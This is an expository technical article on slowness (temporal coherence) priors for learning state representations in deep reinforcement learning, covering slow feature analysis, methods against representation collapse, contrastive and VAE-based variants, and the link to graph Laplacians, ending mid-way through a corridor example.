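# Slowness priors for state representations in deep reinforcement learning, and when they help generalisation

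## What is a slowness prior, and what does a reinforcement learning agent use it for?

A slowness prior is a preference, built into the training of a learning system, for internal descriptions that change little from one moment to the next. Researchers also call it temporal smoothness or temporal coherence. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. The prior shapes how the agent turns raw sensor readings, usually camera images, into a short list of numbers that it uses to make decisions. Researchers hope that the things that change slowly are the ones that matter, such as where a robot is, which room it is in, and what object stands in front of it. The prior is easy to apply because it needs no labels or rewards, only a recording in the right order. Whether it also helps an agent in places and on tasks outside its training depends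 a good deal on what has changed.

### The agent and its encoder

*Robot Navigation using Reinforcement Learning and Slow Feature Analysis* (Böhmer, 2012) describes a robot that drives around a small walled arena with a camera on its head. The *state* is whatever determines what can happen next, here the robot's position and heading. The robot has no direct access to the state and instead gets an *observation*, the camera image. At each time step it takes an *action*, such as turning or driving forward, and receives a *reward*, a single number. The reward was positive when the robot entered an unmarked goal area and negative when it came too close to a wall.

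A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. To compare policies one needs the *value function*, the total future reward that the agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s\right]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, so a spot next to the goal has a higher value than a far corner. An agent that can estimate the value of each available action only needs to take the one with the highest value.

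Learning directly from images is difficult because even small ones contain many numbers. The images in *Learning Robotic Perception Through Prior Knowledge* (Jonschkowski, 2018) are only 16 by 16 pixels with three colour channels, but each contains 768 numbers. The distance between two images is also a poor guide to the distance between two states. If a robot turns its head a few degrees, most pixels change even though the robot has not moved to a new place. Many agents therefore have an *encoder*, the part of the network that turns an observation $o_t$ into a *representation* $z_t = \phi(o_t)$, a much shorter vector of features (two or five in Jonschkowski's work). The policy or value function then takes $z_t$ as input. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025), a good encoder makes the value function easier to fit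 and reduces overfitting to noise in the images.

How should the encoder learn? Reward alone is a thin signal, and there is a circularity that Jonschkowski points out: to know which images amount to the same situation for the task, the robot would have to have solved the task, and it cannot solve the task without a suitable representation. One way out is an *auxiliary loss*, an extra training objective that engineers add to the main one with some weight λ:

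$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

A slowness penalty fits this slot easily. It compares the encoder's outputs at successive steps, so it needs no additional network to make predictions.

The encoder can also be trained before any rewards are introduced. Böhmer's robot first drove around at random, and a slowness method learned a set of filters from the video alone. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then estimated values as weighted sums of the filter outputs. The resulting controller navigated successfully in about 80% of test trials. Because the filters were learned without rewards, the same set could be used for a second task with a different goal. However, the filters only worked in one room, and Böhmer wrote that they "will not work anywhere else".

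### Why slow things might be the useful ones

Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis: A Theoretical Analysis of Optimal Free Responses*, bases the basic argument on a difference in timescales. The objects around us usually change over several seconds, but the response of a single receptor in the retina changes much faster, because a tiny eye movement or a small shift of a textured surface alters the light that falls on it. Similarly, as the robot drives past a striped wall, a given pixel flickers between light and dark, while the robot's position changes slowly and the room stays the same.

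All of this information arrives in the same images. If a function of the image varies slowly even though every pixel fluctuates, it probably represents a fact about the world rather than about the sensor. Wiskott adds that the slowness must come about "in a nontrivial way", which rules out averaging over time and outputting a constant. Averaging would give the robot a blurred estimate of where it had been over the last minute instead of its current position, so the function may read only the current frame. Ruling out a constant output takes more care.

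### The slow feature analysis problem

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow Feature Analysis: Unsupervised Learning of Invariances*, turned the intuition into an optimisation problem and a method for solving it, slow feature analysis or SFA. Given an input signal $x(t)$ and a family of permitted functions, the task is to find functions $g_1, \dots, g_J$ whose outputs $y_j(t) = g_j(x(t))$ each minimise

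$$\Delta(y_j) = \langle \dot{y}_j^2 \rangle$$

subject to

$$\langle y_j \rangle = 0, \qquad \langle y_j^2 \rangle = 1, \qquad \langle y_i y_j \rangle = 0 \ \text{ for all } i < j.$$

Angle brackets mean an average over time and the dot means rate of change, so Δ is the mean squared speed of a feature, and slower features have a lower Δ. The features must have zero mean and unit variance, and must be uncorrelated with each other.

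Unit variance stops the features from shrinking. Halving an output cuts its Δ to a quarter, so without this condition Δ could be minimised by shrinking every output to zero. This is *collapse*, where the representation is constant and carries no information. The zero-mean condition is needed because $\langle y^2 \rangle$ equals the variance only when the mean is zero. Without it, an output that is always 1 would satisfy $\langle y^2 \rangle = 1$ and have a Δ of zero. Seabrook and Wiskott (2025), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, also treat a version without the zero-mean condition, and they number its outputs from 0 instead of 1, which leaves a place for the constant output.

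Decorrelation stops the features from all being copies of the slowest one. It also orders them, so that the second feature is the slowest signal uncorrelated with the first, and so on. But uncorrelated features can still carry the same information. The signals cos *t* and cos 2*t* are uncorrelated over a full cycle, yet the second equals 2cos²*t* − 1, so it adds no information to the first. Several slow features can therefore be functions of a single quantity, such as position along a corridor.

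For a fixed set of input signals, the problem has an exact solution. One rescales and recombines the inputs so that they are uncorrelated, with zero mean and unit variance, then forms the matrix of average products of their time derivatives. The eigenvectors of that matrix with the smallest eigenvalues give the weights of the slow features, and the eigenvalues are their Δ values. To get nonlinear functions of the input, one adds products and powers of the inputs before following the same steps. Deep networks have no such closed-form solution, and their training replaces the constraints with penalty terms, as in the version that *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for an encoder.

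### A worked example

Suppose the robot patrols a corridor, going there and back once a minute, so that its position traces a sine wave. Since sin² averages one half, the unit-variance version is $y(t) = \sqrt{2}\sin(wt)$, where *w* is the frequency in radians per second. Its derivative is $\sqrt{2}\,w\cos(wt)$, whose square averages *w*², so Δ = *w*². For the patrol, *w* is 2π/60, or about 0.105, and Δ is about 0.011. A pixel that brightens and darkens every six seconds as stripes pass oscillates ten times as fast, so its Δ is a hundred times larger, about 1.1.

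Because of the squaring, a small amount of contamination can increase Δ substantially. A feature that gets 99% of its variance from the patrol and 1% from the flickering pixel has a Δ of about 0.022, twice that of the patrol signal alone.

Cameras produce discrete frames, so in practice the difference between a feature's values in neighbouring frames replaces the derivative. Seabrook and Wiskott show that Δ then equals 2(1 − *C*), where *C* is the correlation between a feature's value in one frame and in the next. For the sine wave this gives 2(1 − cos *w*), with *w* now in radians per frame, which is close to *w*² when *w* is small. A feature that is pure noise from frame to frame has a Δ of 2. *H-JEPA* (2026), a paper on models that learn to predict and plan from images, uses the same quantity and calls it temporal roughness.

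Wiskott also worked out the slowest possible outputs when the input imposes no limits. The slowest is half a cosine wave stretched across the whole recording, followed by a full wave, then one and a half. An encoder flexible enough to memorise every frame of a single recording could produce that half wave exactly, but its output would track the time elapsed in the recording rather than the state of the environment.

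### Smoothness over time and smoothness over inputs

A slowness prior favours representations in which $\phi(o_{t+1})$ lies near $\phi(o_t)$ for consecutive frames of a trajectory. It is easily confused with the more familiar property of smoothness over inputs, where $\phi(o)$ lies near $\phi(o')$ whenever the two images resemble each other, whether or not the robot ever saw them in succession.

Slowness and input smoothness can have different effects in ordinary situations. When someone switches on the lights, nearly every pixel changes within a frame. A slow representation should hardly change, but an encoder that is smooth over inputs can still produce a very different representation. Conversely, two corridors on different floors may look almost identical. Input smoothness pushes their representations together, but the slowness penalty does not, because the robot never passes from one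 to the other in a single step. Data augmentation, which Echchahed and Castro treat as a separate class, rotates, shifts or recolours an image and trains the agent to respond to the altered copy as it would to the original. The slowness penalty instead compares observations from consecutive time steps.

Ultimately, an agent needs states with nearby representations to have similar values, even if their images look nothing alike. Echchahed and Castro call this third property continuity. Slowness helps with this only to the extent that states close together in time also have similar values. The penalty applies only to frames from the training trajectories, so it does not determine what the encoder will output for a wall colour that never appeared in them.

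### Three ways for the world to be different

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a family of related environments, each specified by a *context* that stays fixed during an episode (one run from start to finish) but may differ between episodes. In *zero-shot* generalisation, the agent trains on some contexts and is then tested on others without further training. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, agents usually train on 200 levels and are tested on the full range. The generalisation gap is the average return on the training contexts minus the average return on the test contexts. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, so a small gap proves little without the test return.

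For slowness priors, it is useful to sort the possible changes into three kinds. The appearance can change, as when someone repaints the arena or dims the lights but leaves the walls and the goal in place. The layout or dynamics can change, as when the walls move or the floor becomes slippery. The goal can also change, as when the reward moves to another corner. The survey's example is a self-driving car, which encounters new weather and light, new streets and road surfaces, and new destinations.

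These are different problems for an encoder. New paint can make the encoder fail even when the right behaviour hasn't changed. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) isolates this case by changing only what the agent sees and keeping the dynamics and rewards the same. The gap in success rate between training and test was 86.8% with image filters and 53.3% with changed backgrounds. A new goal in a familiar room doesn't change the encoder's inputs, so features learned without reward have a fair chance of remaining useful. A new layout falls somewhere in between, since the images may look familiar while the paths between places have changed.

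An agent's success under one kind of change is weak evidence that it will succeed under another. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) compared published benchmark results and ran their own grid-world experiments. They found that the ranking of methods varied with the part of the environment that changed, and that no method came first under every change. The available tests also cover these changes unevenly. Of the 55 environments in the 2021 survey, 42 varied the states an agent could start from and 29 the observations, but only 20 varied the reward and 19 the dynamics, and none varied the reward alone.

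### From trace rules to robotic priors

The idea predates deep reinforcement learning. Wiskott credits an early description to Geoffrey Hinton in 1989 and lists learning rules by Peter Földiák and Graeme Mitchison from 1991. Földiák's was a *trace rule*, in which a model neuron adjusts its connections according to a running average of its own recent activity, so that successive images come to excite the same neuron. Wiskott and Sejnowski's SFA replaced these step-by-step rules with a direct solution. In their simple model of the visual system, stacked SFA modules learned to recognise one-dimensional objects regardless of position, size or rotation. A few training objects were enough for good generalisation to new ones, although performance fell when the network had to learn several invariances at once. By 2010 researchers were using SFA to represent the postures of a humanoid robot and to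 solve reinforcement learning tasks from images. Jonschkowski and Brock (2014), in *State Representation Learning in Robotics*, then made slowness one of five "robotic priors", which they developed further in a 2015 journal article. They tied it to Newton's first law, since physical objects have inertia and change their velocity only gradually. The other four priors are that few properties of the world matter for a task, that the same action causes the same amount of change, that state and action together determine the reward, and that they also determine what changes. Jonschkowski combined slowness with these priors because SFA ignores actions and rewards, so it cannot distinguish slow features that the task needs from those it does not. The slowness term in the combined loss is the mean squared change of the representation, with no variance constraint. A different term counteracts collapse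 by pushing apart the representations of situations in which the same action earned different rewards.

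## How can change over time be penalised without erasing the representation?

In its simplest form, a slowness penalty is the average squared distance between the representations of consecutive observations:

$$L_{\text{slow}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \|z_{t+1} - z_t\|^2$$

Without SFA's variance constraint, a constant representation is the best solution because it brings this penalty to zero. Shrinking the features also lowers the penalty, even before they become constant. In *Gradient-Based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening*, Schüler, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2019) trained a linear model on artificial mixtures of waves using only this penalty, and every output became a noisy constant.

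Relying on the reinforcement learning objective to prevent this is risky, even though an agent can't estimate values from a constant. *DeepMDP* (2019) describes an encoder that learned by predicting rewards and its own next output. A constant output is perfectly predictable, so predicting the next output has the same trivial optimum as slowness, and in practice all the representations went to zero. The researchers gave the reward loss more influence, but the agent matched a baseline with a random representation only after they also trained the encoder to reconstruct its input.

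### Whitening

SFA's constraints rule out collapse entirely. For a linear feature $y = w^\top x$ of zero-mean inputs, let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\dot{C}$ the matrix of average products of their frame-to-frame differences. The task is to minimise $w^\top \dot{C} w$ subject to $w^\top C w = 1$, and the solutions satisfy

$$\dot{C} w = \lambda C w$$

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem because $C$ appears on the right, where an ordinary one would have no matrix. It combines the rescaling and eigenvector steps of the SFA solution in one equation, and λ is again the feature's Δ value.

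The method is exact and has no weights to tune, but researchers must choose the nonlinear functions of the input in advance, and the number of functions grows quickly. According to Schüler and colleagues, adding all the quadratic terms to a greyscale image of 180 by 90 pixels produces more than 131 million inputs. Researchers have avoided this by stacking small SFA modules and solving each layer separately, which only works well if features that are slow locally combine into features that are slow globally.

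Schüler and colleagues instead put the constraint inside a deep network, as a final layer that *whitens* the outputs, meaning that it gives them zero mean, unit variance and no correlation. For each mini-batch (the small sample of data used in one update), the layer centres the outputs and computes their covariance matrix $C$. It then starts from a random vector $u$ and repeats

$$u \leftarrow \frac{Cu}{\|Cu\|}$$

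until $u$ settles on the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ. The layer subtracts $\lambda u u^\top$ from $C$ and starts again to find the next eigenvector. Finally, it multiplies the centred outputs by

$$W = \sum_j \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_j}}\, u_j u_j^\top$$

Every step is differentiable, so the slowness penalty on the whitened outputs can train all the layers below. Shrinking the features no longer lowers the loss because the whitening layer scales them back up.

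On the wave mixtures, this method found features about as slow as the exact solution. It helped much more when the researchers distorted the signals nonlinearly. For a network with three hidden layers, training one layer at a time gave an average Δ of 0.184, while training the whole network through the whitening layer gave 0.0009.

Training becomes unstable if the eigenvector step is repeated too few times. The mini-batch also has to contain more frames than there are features, because otherwise some eigenvalues are zero and the layer can't divide by their square roots. Very small eigenvalues cause a milder problem, since the layer then amplifies what may be mostly noise. Whitening also gives every feature the same variance, even when the environment has fewer slow quantities than there are features. The spare features then fill up with redundant or faster content.

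### Variance and covariance penalties

A cheaper option is to treat the SFA constraints as targets and penalise the encoder for missing them. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* adds two terms to the slowness penalty, where $C$ is now the covariance matrix of the *d* output features:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}(C_{jj} - 1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

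A constant encoder still has a slowness penalty of zero, but it now has a variance penalty of 1. The correlation term also matters, because when Schüler and colleagues enforced only unit variance, their model extracted nearly the same slow feature several times.

These terms need no eigenvectors, but the optimiser can trade them against slowness. Suppose a feature has variance *v* and would have slowness Δ at unit variance. Ignoring correlations, it contributes

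$$\Delta v + \frac{(v-1)^2}{d}$$

to the unweighted sum, which is smallest at $v = 1 - d\Delta/2$. With 32 features and one frame per second, the corridor patrol from the earlier example (Δ of about 0.011) keeps around 82% of its variance. Any feature with a Δ above 2/32, or about 0.06, shrinks to nothing. The loss therefore removes moderately fast features altogether unless the slowness term gets a smaller weight.

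Choosing the weights is the main practical difficulty. PLDM is a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what follows from an agent's actions. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) describes its training algorithm, which has five loss terms and four weights. The terms are a prediction loss, variance, covariance and slowness terms, and an inverse dynamics loss, which trains the representation to reveal the action between two states. The same paper describes a newer model, LeWM, that replaces these anti-collapse terms with one, SIGReg, which pushes the distribution of representations towards a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. In practice, only SIGReg's weight needs tuning.

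Variances and covariances also constrain the shape of a distribution only loosely, since very different distributions can share the same ones. In *LpWM*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that this is one reason a model with variance and covariance penalties planned less well than theirs in a block-pushing task. Matching the whole distribution still allows slow-feature collapse, described in *H-JEPA*, where the representation differs between episodes but is constant within each one.

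### Pushing unrelated frames apart

Instead of constraining the features, one can act on the distances between states. De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating State Representation Learning Into Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paired the slowness penalty with a diversity term when they trained a simulated racing car:

$$L_{\text{div}} = e^{-\|z_x - z_y\|^2}$$

Here *x* and *y* are non-consecutive observations, and the loss averages the term over pairs in a mini-batch. The term equals 1 when the two representations are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart.

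Suppose the representation places neighbouring frames 0.1 apart and all other pairs 1 apart. The slowness penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 and the diversity term is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, for a total of 0.38. The constant solution has no slowness penalty but a diversity term of 1, so its total is 1, which is worse.

The two terms together also determine the scale of the representation. If the encoder doubles all distances, the slowness penalty rises to 0.04 but the diversity term drops to 0.02, and the total falls to 0.06. In this example, the total is lowest at a little over twice the original scale. Beyond that, the slowness penalty grows faster than the diversity term shrinks.

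However, the representation still collapses if the slowness term is weighted too heavily. At a weight of 100, spreading the representations out always adds more to the slowness penalty than it takes off the diversity term, so the constant solution has the lowest loss. For a noisy feature that changes as much between neighbouring frames as between random ones, a weight of 1 is enough to cause this. The diversity term also can't restore variation once the encoder has become constant, because its gradient is zero when two representations are identical and so doesn't push them apart.

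The diversity term adds almost no computation, but it doesn't require the features to differ from each other. Random sampling also sometimes selects two frames from the same place. If the robot returns to a doorway after five minutes, the loss may push the representations of the two views apart even though both views show the same state.

### Contrastive losses

Contrastive learning turns the same idea into a recognition problem. Given a frame, the encoder has to make its true neighbour in time (the positive) easier to pick out than a set of other frames (the negatives). A common version is InfoNCE:

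$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp f(z_i, z_i^{+})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp f(z_i, z_j^{+})}$$

The function *f* scores how well two representations match, and $z_i^{+}$ is the representation of frame *i*'s neighbour, a frame shortly after it. The neighbours of the other frames in the batch serve as negatives. A constant encoder gives every candidate the same score, so its loss is log *N* for a batch of *N* frames, or about 5.5 when *N* is 256. The loss approaches zero when the correct neighbour scores far above the negatives.

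How much the encoder learns depends on the negatives. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a strategy game in which the current frame shows the player's base with five workers in daylight, and the positive shows nearly the same scene a few seconds later. Negatives drawn from the whole game may show a different part of the map, another enemy or a much larger army. These are so easy to distinguish from the positive that the loss soon nears zero and learning stops, and the representation may contain nothing about what the workers are doing. Harder negatives from the same situation would make the encoder capture such details, but they also increase the risk of pushing apart states that are close.

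Repulsion alone isn't enough either, because the information about how states are connected comes from temporal neighbours. In *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023), a model with only a negative-sampling loss spaced its state representations evenly, regardless of how the environment connected the states.

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*, used a related pair of losses to train a world model on mazes and a Minecraft map. They scaled each representation *p* to length 1, which fixes the overall scale, and penalised the distances between all frames in a short window. To counter collapse they added a uniformity loss:

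$$L_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-2\|p_i - p_j\|^2}\right]$$

The average runs over pairs from different trajectories. This loss is 0 for a constant encoder and −4 if all such pairs are at right angles. Both losses would allow an encoder to map each trajectory to its own single point, but the model also had to reconstruct every frame, which discourages this.

Xia and colleagues checked the result by training a small network to read the agent's position and heading from the representation. Compared with a standard model that only reconstructed frames, the error fell from 0.082 to 0.031 in the small maze, from 0.106 to 0.058 in the large one and from 0.137 to 0.081 in Minecraft. The new encoder also combined information from several past frames, which adds computation, so the losses may not explain all of the improvement.

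Some methods use no negative samples and instead compare the encoder's output with that of a *target encoder*, a second copy whose weights slowly follow the first's and receive no gradients. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) reports that the target encoder was necessary when the loss had no negative samples, because the encoder otherwise gave every input the same representation. This approach requires memory for a second network. It also gives a weaker guarantee against collapse, since a constant representation still minimises the loss and only the training dynamics keep the encoder from learning one.

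### Reconstruction with a temporal prior

A decoder offers a different kind of protection. If a second network has to rebuild each image from its representation, a constant won't do, because the decoder could then only produce the same image every time. The usual framework is the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over representations with mean μ and covariance Σ. With a slowness term, training maximises

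$$L_{\text{rec}} - \beta L_{\text{b}} - \lambda L_{\text{slow}}$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures reconstruction quality, $L_{\text{b}}$ keeps the encoder's distributions near a standard Gaussian, and β and λ are weights. Without the slowness term this is known as a β-VAE.

Struckmeier, Tiwari and Kyrki (2023), in *Autoencoding slow representations for semi-supervised data-efficient regression*, compared several choices of $L_{\text{slow}}$. The plainest penalises the absolute or squared difference between the means of two frames. SlowVAE, which Klindt and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses

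$$L_{\text{slow}} = \mathbb{E}_{z_t}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1})\,\|\,p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t)\big)\right]$$

The distribution *q* is the encoder's output for the next frame, and *p* is a Laplace distribution centred on the current representation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far *q* is from *p*. A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, which suits a world where, at any moment, most things stay still and a few move. It penalises absolute differences, so a move of length 1 along one feature has a penalty of 1, while a move of the same length split equally between two features has a penalty of about 1.41. A squared penalty would be the same for both. SlowVAE therefore favours representations in which each feature tracks one thing that can change by itself.

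Struckmeier and colleagues proposed their own version, S-VAE, which models the representation as a random walk:

$$L_{\text{slow}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_j - \mu_i,\; \Sigma_i + \Sigma_j)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,\; \Delta t\,\sigma^2 I)\big)$$

Here Δ*t* is the time between frames *i* and *j*, and σ² is the variance allowed per time step. The further apart the frames are, the more change the loss permits.

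The study tested whether slow representations reduce the need for labelled data. The researchers trained each model on unlabelled video, froze the encoder, and then trained a small network on top using between 1/128 and all of the labels. The tasks were to estimate the velocity of a bouncing ball, to copy the actions of two Pong players, and to estimate the motion of a human-controlled agent in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment. With few labels, every model with a slowness term outperformed the β-VAE on the ball and Pong tasks. SlowVAE and S-VAE matched the β-VAE's performance with up to ten times fewer labels.

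The results were weaker in DeepMind Lab. The methods differed less with fewer than 1,500 labelled examples, and the simple absolute and squared penalties gave no significant improvement over the β-VAE. S-VAE did best when more labels were available. This is good evidence that slowness can reduce the number of labels needed, but all the tasks were supervised and the test data came from the same environments as the training data. An agent learning from reward collects its own data and has no such labels.

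Reconstruction can also fail as a safeguard. In Pong, some SlowVAE models with large β and λ could no longer reconstruct the images and also did badly on the task. Even when models could still reconstruct the images, more slowness wasn't a reliable sign of quality. Struckmeier and colleagues compared the length of each path through the representation with the straight-line distance between its ends. Stronger slowness penalties gave shorter paths, as expected, but this measure didn't correlate with performance. Reconstruction also requires training a decoder, and its loss favours storing whatever fills many pixels, so a small ball may contribute less to it than the wall behind the ball.

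### Slowing the set of active features

All these penalties limit how far the representation moves. Kuang and colleagues tried a looser constraint in a world model whose features are never negative and are often exactly zero. The set of non-zero features is the *support*. Ideally, the support would indicate the kind of situation, such as whether a robot arm is touching a cube, and the sizes of the non-zero features would give the details.

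Their temporal Jaccard loss discourages abrupt changes of support. The Jaccard index of two sets is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union. Because this has no useful gradient, the researchers used a soft version:

$$J_S(x, y) = \frac{\sum_i \min(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i \max(x_i, y_i) + \epsilon}, \qquad L_{\text{TJ}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(1 - J_S(z_t, z_{t+1})\big)$$

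The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If a representation changes from (1, 0.5, 0) to (1, 0, 0.5), the minima add up to 1 and the maxima to 2, so the loss is about 0.5. Halving every feature of every frame leaves this value almost unchanged, which removes the incentive to shrink the features. But a constant code still has a loss of almost zero, so the model needs a separate term, which matches the distribution of the features to a target with many zeros. The soft version also penalises changes in the size of the active features, not only changes in the support. A change from (1, 0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.25, 0) keeps the same features active but still gives a loss of about 0.5.

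In a simulated task with a robot arm and a cube, the loss changed what the support tracked. Without it, changes in the support correlated strongly with the arm's motion (0.87) and hardly at all with contact between gripper and cube (0.05). At the strongest setting, the correlation with arm motion fell to 0.40, while those with contact and cube motion rose to 0.61 and 0.80. Planning success did not change, though the task may have been too easy to show a benefit because the goals were only 25 steps away. For now, the main reason to use this loss is interpretability. In a separate navigation task, adding it raised the success rate in some settings and lowered it slightly in another.

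### One training step with a reinforcement learning loss

Q-learning estimates $Q(z, a)$, the expected future reward for taking action *a* in the state that *z* represents and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent stores its experience in a *replay buffer* as tuples of observation, action, reward and next observation. Each tuple contains two consecutive frames, so the slowness penalty can use it directly, even when the program samples tuples in random order. One update with the slowness and diversity pair goes as follows:

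1. Draw a mini-batch of tuples $(o, a, r, o')$ and encode both observations to get $z$ and $z'$.
2. Compute the target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{-}(z', a')$, where $Q^{-}$ is an older copy of the Q-network. If the episode has ended, the target is just *r*.
3. Compute the reinforcement learning loss $L_{\text{RL}} = (Q(z, a) - y)^2$.
4. Compute $\|z' - z\|^2$ for each tuple, and the diversity term for pairs of observations from different tuples.
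5. Add the losses, $L = L_{\text{RL}} + c\,(c_1 L_{\text{slow}} + c_2 L_{\text{div}})$, and adjust the weights of the encoder and Q-network to reduce the total.

Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.95 and the older network's estimate for the best next action is 2.0, so the target is 1.9. If the current estimate is 1.5, the reinforcement learning loss is 0.4² = 0.16. With the distances from the diversity example, $c = 0.5$ and the other weights at 1, the total loss is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.35. The encoder receives gradients from all three terms, but the Q-network's output layers receive them only from $L_{\text{RL}}$.

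In an actor-critic method, one network estimates values (the critic) and another chooses actions (the actor). Their losses replace $L_{\text{RL}}$, and the rest of the step stays the same because the slowness and diversity terms don't depend on actions or rewards.

### Choosing the weight

The sizes of the losses are a poor guide to choosing their weights, because training depends on their gradients. In the example, the reinforcement learning loss is 16 times the slowness penalty. The gradient of the slowness penalty with respect to $z$ has length 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If *Q* changes by one unit per unit of $z$, the gradient of the reinforcement learning loss has length 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is only four times as large.

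De Bruin and colleagues set the weight of each auxiliary loss once, so that the losses' gradients at the representation were similar in size early in training. They then chose the overall weight *c* so that the auxiliary gradient was about half as large as the reinforcement learning gradient. Reducing *c* from 0.5 to 0.05 made little difference, but they didn't try larger values and used only one simulator. They also scaled all the auxiliary losses together, so the result doesn't show how sensitive training is to the slowness weight.

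The weight can also change during training. *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (2026) does this for a penalty on smoothness over inputs, on the grounds that a fixed penalty can help early and become too restrictive once the model fits better:

$$\lambda_T = \max\left(\frac{\lambda_0}{\sqrt{1 + T/c}},\; \lambda_{\min}\right)$$

Here *T* counts updates and *c* sets how fast the weight declines. The weight halves after 3*c* updates and reaches a tenth of its initial value after 99*c*, unless it hits the minimum first. The same schedule could apply to a slowness penalty, but the anti-collapse terms have to stay strong enough to counter the remaining slowness weight.

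### Pretraining, joint training and alternating updates

The simplest arrangement is to pretrain the encoder before any reinforcement learning, as Böhmer did for his robot. If the encoder is then frozen, the policy and value function learn from a fixed representation. But reward can't influence what the encoder keeps, and if the encoder has discarded something the task needs, training the policy can't recover it. Fine-tuning the encoder avoids this problem. In de Bruin and colleagues' racing tests, a frozen encoder was not competitive with one that kept learning.

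Joint training uses the combined loss from the start, so reward can preserve a fast-changing feature that the slowness penalty would otherwise suppress. But each auxiliary update also changes the Q-network's inputs. De Bruin and colleagues point out that the values of different actions usually differ by only a small fraction of their size. If turning left is worth 10.0 and turning right 9.9, an error of just over 1% in one of them can reverse the choice. The agent then collects different data, which can destabilise learning further.

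They proposed alternating updates to limit this. The program selects the experiences for the next few updates and records the current Q-values $Q_i$ for them. It then trains on the auxiliary losses plus a term that penalises changes to those values:

$$L_{Q\text{fix}} = \big(Q(z, a) - Q_i(z, a)\big)^2$$

It then performs the same number of updates with the ordinary Q-learning loss. This lets the encoder rearrange its features while the agent's preferences between actions stay roughly the same. The procedure requires more computation and adds another weight. Early in training, it can also hold the network to Q-values that are still wrong.

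## Why can slow features represent how good a state is?

The losses in the previous section train an encoder to produce features that change little from one step to the next. If we leave images aside for now and assume that the agent can tell all its states apart, the slowest features are those that vary most smoothly over the graph of transitions between states. Value functions are usually smooth on the same graph, because a state is worth roughly as much as the states that follow it.

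### From transitions to a graph

The map is a graph with a node for every state and an edge wherever the agent can step from one state to another. Under a fixed policy, the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s)$, and in the long run it spends a fraction $\rho(s)$ of its time in $s$. The weight of an edge reflects how often the agent crosses it, averaged over the two directions:

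$$W(s,s') = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\rho(s)P(s'|s) + \rho(s')P(s|s')\right]$$

The probabilities depend on the policy as well as the environment, so the same building gives a different graph if the agent behaves differently.

The *graph Laplacian* $L$ compares a feature's value in each state with its average over the neighbouring states:

$$(Lf)(s) = f(s) - \frac{1}{\rho(s)}\sum_{s'} W(s,s')\,f(s')$$

If $f$ is constant, the result is zero everywhere. It is large where a state's value stands out from those around it.

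The link with slowness takes three lines of algebra. As before, angle brackets mean an average over time. Expanding the squared change of a feature gives

$$\begin{aligned}\left\langle (f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t))^2 \right\rangle &= \langle f(s_{t+1})^2\rangle + \langle f(s_t)^2\rangle - 2\langle f(s_t)f(s_{t+1})\rangle \\ &= 2\langle f^2\rangle - 2\sum_{s,s'} W(s,s')f(s)f(s') \\ &= 2\,\langle f \cdot Lf\rangle\end{aligned}$$

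The first two terms are equal because $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ have the same long-run distribution. Swapping $s$ and $s'$ leaves the product $f(s)f(s')$ unchanged, so the last term depends only on the two-way weights $W$. The left-hand side is SFA's Δ and $\langle f \cdot Lf\rangle$ is the Laplacian's *quadratic form*, so minimising one is the same as minimising the other.

Under SFA's constraints, the solutions are the eigenvectors of $L$ with the lowest eigenvalues. An eigenvector $f$ with $Lf = \lambda f$ has a Δ of 2λ. The *Laplacian representation* of a state is the list of the first few eigenvectors' values at that state. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018) developed this representation for general state spaces in *The Laplacian in RL*, including continuous spaces whose states can't be listed.

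The result depends on SFA's constraints. If a loss prevents collapse in another way, such as with the diversity term or by reconstructing images, the features that minimise it may not be these eigenvectors.

### A corridor of five cells

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five cells. At each step it goes left or right with equal probability, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. When it is in an end cell, it therefore stays put half the time, and in the long run it visits all five cells equally often.

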